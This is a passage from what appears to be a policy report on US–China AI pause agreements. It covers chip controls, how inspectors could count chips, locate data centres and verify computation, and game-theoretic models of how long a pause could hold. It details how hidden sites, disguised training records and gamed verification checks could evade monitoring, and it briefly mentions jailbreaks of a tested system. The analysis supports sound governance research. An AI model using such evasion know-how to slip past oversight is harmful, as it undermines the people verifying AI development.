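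The invented payoffs used earlier show when such a threat would be credible. Suppose successful sabotage leads to a joint pause, failed sabotage leaves the United States pausing alone, and any attempt carries a 20 percent chance of a war with a payoff of 0. If the United States puts the risk of catastrophe at 60 percent when one country races and 70 percent when both do, it should prefer sabotage to rejoining the race if the chance of success is above 34 percent. If it puts those risks at 20 and 30 percent, the threshold rises to 91 percent.

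So Beijing would have reason to believe the threat only if it thought Washington was afraid of AI. An American president who dismissed the danger would struggle to convince anyone that he would risk a war over it.

Threatening to attack or sabotage Chinese training runs is a poor basis for a pause today, because a run would probably produce only a somewhat better model, and few people would think stopping it was worth a war. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the threat in reserve near the most dangerous stage of AI. Defenders can point out that Beijing would not need to be certain of an attack to be cautious, and that covert sabotage has often stopped short of war.

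### Pressure and agreement

Controls that slow China may also make it less willing to join a pause. The November rule came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion" and said it violated what the two sides had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

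China has the means to retaliate. Under an informal bargain, Washington had held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. Beijing had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November, and could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. The next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for the same day. The rule strained relations, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Bessent said it produced an understanding on military AI.

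Controls also give China more reason to build its own chips. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9 percent after the November announcement, while those of MiniMax and Zhipu fell more than 6 percent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. American Affairs reports that AI competition with the United States is now the main reason China is developing its own chipmaking tools. Epoch says that as controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, developers find faults in Huawei's software that the company can then fix.

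But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency, and looser American controls would not have ended that policy. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips again in July 2025, Beijing restricted their import, much as it later did with the H200. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China wants to stop depending on the United States within two or three years, and that the new rule had sped up the timeline but not changed the goal. Epoch's forecasts suggest that becoming self-sufficient would take much longer.

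The delay from existing controls therefore probably outweighs their effect on Chinese industry for the rest of this decade. Their effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. Chip controls work slowly because China keeps the chips it already has, while a one-sided pause might last less than a year. Controls already in place would help the United States during such a pause, but new ones imposed halfway through would do little to slow China before the pause ended and could easily disrupt talks about a joint pause.

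Washington could also offer to relax its chip controls if China joined. Chips that would help China win a race are less dangerous in a data center that inspectors can watch, so the United States could trade access to them for limits on training. Bessent might negotiate both the access and the limits, since he leads the AI dialogue and, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times, pushed through the November 2026 rule restricting rented chips. But Beijing would want some assurance that the access would last, and a promise alone would probably not be enough, since Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026 and adopted that rule ten months later.

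## What inspectors would have to check in a joint pause

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would need to know that the other had stopped. Inspectors would have to find out how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are computing, and what AI researchers are working on. Governments could begin counting and locating chips almost immediately, using methods they already use in arms control. But nobody has finished building the equipment needed to tell what a running chip is doing without learning its owner's secrets.

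### The limits to be checked

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the most detailed rules. Besides banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, it would set three lower limits:

- Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to continue training a model that existed before the treaty.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
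- Any group of neighboring or linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The MIRI team estimates that 16 H100s working efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a small group of unmonitored chips is poorly suited to a banned run. But the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training, in about ten weeks, so a developer could break that limit without owning enough chips to fall under monitoring.

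*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, another sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and two set it at 10^27, which is 50 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A higher limit is easier to enforce because a violator needs more chips to exceed it, but it prohibits less training.

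### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factories that make its processor and memory, through packaging and testing, to a declared data center. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Arms control offers precedents. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles gave American and Soviet inspectors 13 years of access to former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty led by Beijing. But a special arrangement already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities, even though Taiwan does not belong to the treaty they enforce. The MIRI team suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

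Inspecting China's own chip factories would be politically sensitive. Inspectors at the chipmaker SMIC would see how many chips it made and how many were defective. Washington could use those numbers to judge how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them, so Beijing would probably want the controls relaxed before it let inspectors in.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for.

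A chip count would be reassuring only if it were nearly complete. If inspectors found 99.9 percent of the 20.2 million chips, they would still miss about 20,000, and 10,000 are enough to train a GPT-4-scale model in two months.

The MIRI draft's register would list chips' serial numbers where they are available, and American prosecutors could use those to find out who had sold smuggled chips. The suppliers would therefore have good reason to help Chinese owners hide the hardware, even if the owners did not fear their own government. An amnesty for past smuggling would probably make the count more accurate.

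### Finding the data centers

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to gather its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors might also have the right to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical inspection of declared sites could start immediately, since inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology. They would visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed.

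Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in several known places. The speed of each answer would limit how far away the chip could be. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signal and its answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. This could reveal less than a visit, perhaps only the chip's region. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Current chips probably don't protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

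To find undeclared sites, governments would combine satellite images, electricity records, sales records, spying and tips. Epoch has used mostly public documents and satellite images to locate data centers that house about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

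A government that wanted to cheat would also try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be hard to hide. Electricity records are less useful here because the government could control them.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret buildings, especially since developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Monitoring production also makes searching easier over time. If every new chip goes to a declared site, inspectors only have to find the chips that were unaccounted for when the agreement began, and those chips gradually become outdated.

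Inspectors need to be able to enter a suspect building quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. The MIRI draft also provides for such inspections, but they would need approval from a council that acts by consensus and starts with only the United States and China. Taken alone, the draft's article on governance would let either country veto an inspection of itself.

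### How small a hidden site could be

The size of the site that inspectors must find depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision often used for training. In practice it might average 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Repeating GPT-4's estimated training compute would then take

2 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 579,000 chip-days.

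With 10,000 chips, the training run would last about 58 days and draw roughly 10 megawatts. A developer who could wait a year would need only about 1,600 chips for the same run. A longer pause therefore makes smaller hidden sites more useful.

Better algorithms further reduce the size of the site needed. The table shows how many chips it would take to train an equally capable model in the same 58 days if the compute required fell each year to a third or a sixth of the previous year's amount.

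| Years after the start | Chips needed if compute falls threefold a year | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (10 megawatts) | 10,000 (10 megawatts) |
| 1 | 3,300 (3.3 megawatts) | 1,700 (1.7 megawatts) |
| 2 | 1,100 (1.1 megawatts) | 280 (0.3 megawatts) |
| 3 | 370 (0.4 megawatts) | 46 (0.05 megawatts) |

Within the first year, at either rate, the site would become too small for satellites to find reliably. Nobody today would need a secret program to get a model as good as GPT-4, because anyone can download a better one. But the same arithmetic applies to larger runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 289 days. After 2.1 years at the slower rate, or 1.3 years at the faster one, 10,000 chips could achieve the same result in the same time.

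The threefold rate is the historical average that the MIRI team uses, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The sixfold rate is a hypothetical case of faster progress. An average can also hide sudden jumps. In the same study, the transformer design alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

However, a small site may not benefit as much as these rates suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important advances save different amounts of compute at different scales. If they save the most in the largest runs, the size a hidden site needs to be would shrink more slowly than the table shows.

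The compute limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four to keep banning the same capability. The largest group of chips that could go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to consider monitoring consumer computers, which the MIRI team doubts anyone could do and thinks nobody should. The draft lets its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, but this would not make home computers easier to inspect.

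### What the chips are computing

Inspectors can most easily verify that a chip is not in use. Nobody can train a model in a data center whose power is off, and inspectors can confirm that it is off with a meter and regular visits. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off their chips whenever inspectors could not otherwise be confident about how the chips were being used. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared sites the more manageable part of the problem.

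Most supporters of a pause want people to be able to keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could not verify rules about data center computations today. It estimates that they could with five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. This estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites.

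Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to check a running data center.

- Security features inside each chip could keep a protected record of its work. This could give the most precise evidence, but both countries would have to trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips might need replacing.
- Devices on the network could copy the data that passes between chips, so that a secure computer could compare it with the work the owner had declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers.
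- Sensors could measure things such as power use to estimate how much computing had taken place. A secure computer would repeat some of the declared work to check that the owner's records were accurate.

Inspectors could also audit how a data center uses its chips. A data center with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year. Its owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors check that the declared work adds up to that total. An unexplained gap of 1.6 percent would be enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's, and a gap of 0.08 percent would be enough to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could hardly estimate the total that precisely from power meters, so a very low limit makes this kind of audit much harder.

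Repeating the work checks whether the declarations are true. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Suppose an owner disguises a secret training run as ordinary customer service, which makes a share *f* of the records false. If inspectors repeat *n* randomly chosen pieces of declared work, and a repeat always exposes a false record, their chance of catching the owner is

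1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1.6 percent of the records are false, 200 checks give inspectors a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.08 percent are false, they need about 4,000 checks for the same chance. Even if each check took a full chip-day, all 4,000 would use a tiny fraction of the data center's yearly computing.

The checks take little computing power, but a false record could be hard to recognize. The same computation can give slightly different results on different runs, and a dishonest owner could design code or data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. Inspectors also need a computer that both governments trust to repeat the work without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

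A cruder method might be ready sooner. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

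But each group of chips could still train a model on its own. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 128 chips would take more than 12 years to match GPT-4's training compute but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Slow connections between groups would therefore help enforce a high compute limit much more than they would MIRI's. Reinforcement learning would also be harder to detect, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks a lot like answering customers.

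Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once. If three independent checks each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, all three would miss it only 6 percent of the time. The advantage would be smaller if the checks shared a weakness. For example, the network devices and the sensors would probably both depend on a trusted computer for their analysis, so a spy who compromised it could defeat both.

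None of these technical systems is ready to use against a government that is trying to cheat. Nvidia already sells chips that can run approved code while hiding the data from everyone else, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this feature would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

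### What researchers are working on

Limits on training cannot stop people from inventing better algorithms. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of these innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

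The number of people who could do such work is also limited. Estimates range from a few thousand, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. A ban would deter most of them, since companies would lose their investors and researchers could go to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

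If that guess is right, a research ban would greatly slow the rate at which hidden sites could shrink. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, to a tenth of today's rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 10 percent a year instead of two-thirds. A site of 10,000 chips would then take about 21 years to shrink to 1,000. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the most determined researchers would carry on and might be among the best.

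Scher lists 28 possible ways to enforce or support such a ban. Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A similar program for AI could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. International inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview factory staff.

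Governments could start all of this quickly, but it might take a long time to work. In the Soviet biological weapons program, the decisive witness defected almost 18 years after the program began expanding. A secret AI project might employ far fewer people, and its leaders could choose them for their loyalty.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Inspectors could work there full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read each company's code and alert inspectors only when it found something suspicious. Programmers already use such tools to look for errors and security flaws, but nobody has shown that the tools can reliably spot banned research that someone is trying to hide.

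Inspectors could also check the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would then want a large data center to make full use of the algorithm. Inspectors would find the algorithm in the training code there, unless the team also had a large hidden site.

Checks on people will become weaker as AI takes over more research. Today a secret project needs chips and skilled people, any of whom could reveal it. Once AI can do the research, a group with enough hidden chips and a copy of a capable model might need almost no staff. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems intensively would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could only monitor the systems they knew about. A pause is therefore easier to verify if it starts before AI can do most research on its own.

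### Secrets that inspection would expose

An inspection thorough enough to reassure one country may endanger the other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A government will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the rival will open its facilities only if what inspectors see would not help anyone attack or overpower it. If the government needs to see more than its rival can safely show, the two cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

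Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. China might have a similar concern about its chip factories, while the United States would worry more about the theft of its models. A complete register of data centers would also give each side a list of targets. The MIRI team counts this as an advantage, because governments could disable concentrated chips more easily if a country broke the treaty. But a government that feared sabotage would see that as a reason not to sign.

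Harack and colleagues call this conflict the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They mainly propose a data center that both countries have inspected and trust, perhaps on neutral ground. It would rerun samples of declared work on protected data, which is meant to let inspectors check whether the records were accurate without seeing the models. Both governments would have to check the center's chips, software and construction thoroughly, since a hidden flaw could expose both countries' secrets.

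Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt most companies and universities. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to remove any data or storage devices. It would also allow more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Armed forces might not accept inspection without that concession, but a military data center is also an obvious place for a secret training run.

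The draft protects companies less. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and the technical body would share information about the run with both the American and Chinese governments. These runs could use only approved methods, so inspections should reveal few new secrets, but American companies would still dislike showing Chinese officials how they train models.

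The MIRI draft would let its council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. Most chips in both countries are American designs, so Beijing might suspect that Washington could disable them on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. China would still want to examine the hardware closely enough to be sure that this rule worked, and chip companies would be reluctant to allow that.

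Scher warns that governments could also use the monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. This risk is relatively low for whistleblower programs and much higher for software that records everything a researcher does, especially where courts cannot restrain the government.

### What could start now

The simplest measures need political agreement more than new technology. The others would take years, and the estimates in the table assume that someone pays for the work and starts it promptly.

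| Measure | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips at declared sites | Can start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Register of every group larger than 16 H100s | 120 days after the treaty takes effect | Scher and colleagues |
| A secure add-on device that checks what a chip does | Under two years to design and test, then time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
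| On-chip security that could resist a competent state | Two to five years to develop, then one to two more to retrofit existing chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Verified rules on computation in data centers | Up to five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Some of these estimates date from 2024, but the remaining wait has not necessarily shortened. In late 2025 the MIRI team had seen no significant progress on secure chips since an earlier study, so it still expected them to take two to five years. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031, not counting any time for retrofitting. The AI Futures Project expects the stage that calls for aggressive pacing to begin between 2027 and 2030, so a pause might have to start with inspectors, cameras and power switches.

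A joint pause would be workable if the two governments were willing to switch off many chips. They could begin with the largest data centers, which are easiest to find. The MIRI team suggests that countries declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days. It also warns that a gradual schedule would give a government more time to hide smaller groups of chips.

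Before any treaty, companies could let outsiders test the equipment in working data centers. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, along with teams of experts who try to defeat each device. The United States would have a diplomatic reason to go first. According to the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster wrote in a post before the September 2026 talks that Washington must first prove that any rules apply equally to American companies, and asked for third-party audits. A trial at an American data center, with Chinese experts invited to examine the equipment but not the models, would partly answer that demand and show whether the devices work.

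## How long a joint pause could hold

A joint pause would freeze what AI can do, but not necessarily the number of chips available to train it. If both countries keep adding chips, a state that breaks the agreement in its third year can advance much faster than one that breaks it in its first month, leaving the other state less time to notice and respond. Li Gan's model, which supplied the catch-up times for a one-sided pause, also estimates when the growing number of chips would make an agreement no longer worth keeping.

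### The shrinking response window

Suppose both countries stop once AI can automate machine learning engineering, with China six months behind. The gap in capability stays the same, but Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles a country's research capacity every year. A secret program that started later would therefore start with more chips.

| Months into the pause when the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to reach the leader |
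|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart training. Inspections that are fast enough in the first month can be too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a violation, they protect the leader at the start of the pause, but a follower that begins cheating after a year will overtake the leader before they discover it.

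### Who decides what

Gan treats the agreement as a game in five steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret advance.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring. In the main example the price is 27 × *m*.
4. Each country decides whether to pause or secretly advance, without knowing what the other has chosen.
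5. If inspectors catch one country in time, the other chooses between restarting, which leads to a race, and continuing to wait.

In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of AI is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs before monitoring costs are then:

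- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- One advances and the other never responds: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the one that advances, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring adds a risk for the cheater, which gets only 1.0 if inspectors catch it within the response window of *w* months. The chance that they miss it is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay if

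e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means *m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

But each country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. This means *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. In general, a pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

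The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the necessary monitoring would be more burdensome than either country would accept. By month 24, the burden of that monitoring would be 1.8, which is more than the gain of 1.5 it would protect.

These conditions do not guarantee a pause. If each country expects the other to cheat, racing is still the best choice for both.

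Deterring cheating in the game also takes little detection. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough, because a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But a government might not accept inspections that miss two out of three breakouts, even if cheating would be irrational. Catching nine out of ten in time would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even in the first month.

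### What would make the pause last longer

The table shows how the last workable month changes when Gan alters one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
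| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. The game no longer applies after month 31.8 because the pause would end before a breakout could succeed, not because deterrence fails at that point.

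In Gan's simulation, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's 10 percent risk makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting. The research does not slow a secret program, so the follower's catch-up time stays the same.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the usual monitoring cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, which is shorter than 4.4, so even these two countries could start a pause. Closer rivals therefore need cheaper inspections before they begin. Offering China more chips in return for joining would also shorten the American response window, unless inspectors could monitor how the chips were used.

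The 55 percent case reflects China's likely objection that a pause would keep it behind. If the United States expects to have more than half of the control over AI, China gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the expected US share is 60 percent, the pause is worth keeping only until month 2.9.

### Why the dates are uncertain

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the chosen values of survival and control, which have a large effect on the results. The game's 40 percent risk from a race is also lower than the 80 percent in Gan's simulation. With the simulated risks, the leader would initially prefer to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout, because joining the race would be so dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research,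 and the pause is then worth keeping only until month 10.4.

A much lower risk doesn't help the pause last either. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but each country gains so little from pausing that it would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Month 18.9 is therefore best read as the result of one set of assumptions, not a forecast.

Gan's main example also fixes China's window for responding to a secret American advance at 12 months, even though American compute grows as well. If the United States could gain a decisive advantage by secretly making 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, China's window would shrink too, and the last workable month would be 12.4. China would have good reason to care more about this window than about the American one.

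The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections could expose. The risk of exposing them may be a bigger obstacle for both governments than the money. Gan also assumes that the cheating country can secretly use its whole research program. If inspectors had counted most of its chips, it would have far fewer to use in secret, so a breakout could take much longer than the table suggests.

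### Freezing chips as well as training

The response window shrinks in this model only because research capacity grows. If an agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stop shrinking. Solving Gan's follower equation without growth in research capacity gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, no matter when the breakout starts. If the chip freeze began a year into the pause, the catch-up time would stay at a little over ten months.

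A chip freeze would not stop people from finding better algorithms, which would let the same chips do more. It would also be expensive, because people would want more chips to run existing models and chipmakers would lose much of their business.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would let existing chips remain in use and monitored factories keep making new ones. They discuss the objection that this leaves too little time to stop a breakout. Dismantling the chips and factories would give other countries much longer to intervene, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more. But people would also lose the use of today's AI, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough without dismantling.

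That is a reasonable answer for secret breakouts, because a hidden program gets no new chips if they all go to monitored sites. It is less convincing for open breakouts, in which a government expels the inspectors and starts training on all the chips it has. Each new chip makes such a breakout faster. The other country would know immediately and could restart with its own larger stock of chips, so the danger depends on whether a lead of a few weeks could be decisive. Such a lead might be decisive near the most dangerous stage of AI development, so a chip freeze would be most valuable then.

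### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a much longer schedule called Plan A. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, and Gan summarize the main terms:

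- **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each other's auditors can inspect.
- **Early 2030s.** Companies continue to train models below a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate, and the resulting models are available worldwide.
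- **2035.** Both countries pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They use that AI, under heavy guard, to work on making more powerful systems safe.
- **2040.** They restart development.

Plan A would allow AI to become far more capable than it is today before the pause. *A short summary of AI 2040* also rejects a permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements tend to collapse; New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A hidden project could eventually succeed. Better chips and algorithms could make dangerous training possible on equipment that inspectors cannot track. And a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

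A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Plan A would also bring the two countries to about the same level of capability, which would make breaking the pause more tempting because the country that did so would immediately take the lead. In Gan's model of two equal countries, a pause can last only 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is decisive, and cannot start at all if a six-month lead is enough.

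Plan A relies on a cheater having very little compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's assumptions support this estimate fairly well. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would work at about 12 percent of full speed. The table extends this calculation to a hidden project that gets no new chips.

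| Share of chips hidden | Years to gain a 6-month lead | Years to gain a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| 5 percent | 2.7 | 6.5 |

The leads are measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If a hidden project needs a 12-month lead, a five-year pause could hold whether the project has 1.5 or 5 percent of the chips. If six months is enough, a project with 1.5 percent would gain that lead just before the pause ended, and one with 5 percent would gain it just over halfway through. Five percent is plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten thought that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips might stay unaccounted for. But chips hidden in 2029 would be a much smaller share of the total by 2035.

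These figures don't account for better algorithms, which a hidden project in 2035 could use expert-level AI to look for. The schedule therefore depends both on finding the chips and on keeping copies of expert-level models inside guarded data centers.

### Entering in stages

The six years between Plan A's agreement and its pause give governments time to build and test their inspection equipment before the response window starts to shrink. In Gan's game, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause by at least a year, so preparation could be worth more than an early start.

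Scher and colleagues at MIRI also propose that countries start with small measures that build confidence and make their AI work more transparent, then add restrictions as political support grows. They point out that past arms control developed this way, and that governments could take the first steps now, even though few leaders would accept the full treaty yet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now favors starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them, according to a summary of a July 2026 interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). This approach lets the United States begin without China's consent and gives Chinese officials actual rules to judge. But any rule that slows American companies reduces the American lead until China follows. The first stage should therefore rely mostly on measures that slow companies little, such as audits, chip registers and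 safety research. More safety research before the pause might also make the threat to restart training more believable, since a race would be less dangerous.

The main argument against a slow start is that a pause gets harder to enforce over time. The MIRI team warns that chips will spread and governments may build secret data centers while negotiations continue. Companies might also train a model that is dangerous just to run. A ban on training would then no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models.

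### Deciding when to end the pause

Finke examined how weapons and environmental treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions that would show the danger had passed and so end the whole treaty. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how an individual state can leave.

Governments can lift a limit on training compute more gradually, by raising it in steps. Finke calls the trigger for such a step a "relaxation condition" and grades the options on four qualities. The first is accuracy, which means the condition reflects whether AI has really become safer to develop, even if companies try to manipulate the result. The second is verifiability, which means there is no doubt about whether the parties have met the condition. The other two are how much freedom each state keeps and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

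| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending the pause on a fixed date is simple, but companies could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models. If ending it depended on avoiding incidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause them on purpose. A global project might become more powerful than any of its members, so governments may never agree to create one.

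Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for raising a treaty's limit, but it is hard to define. Finke gives the example of a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any one of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its limit too soon.

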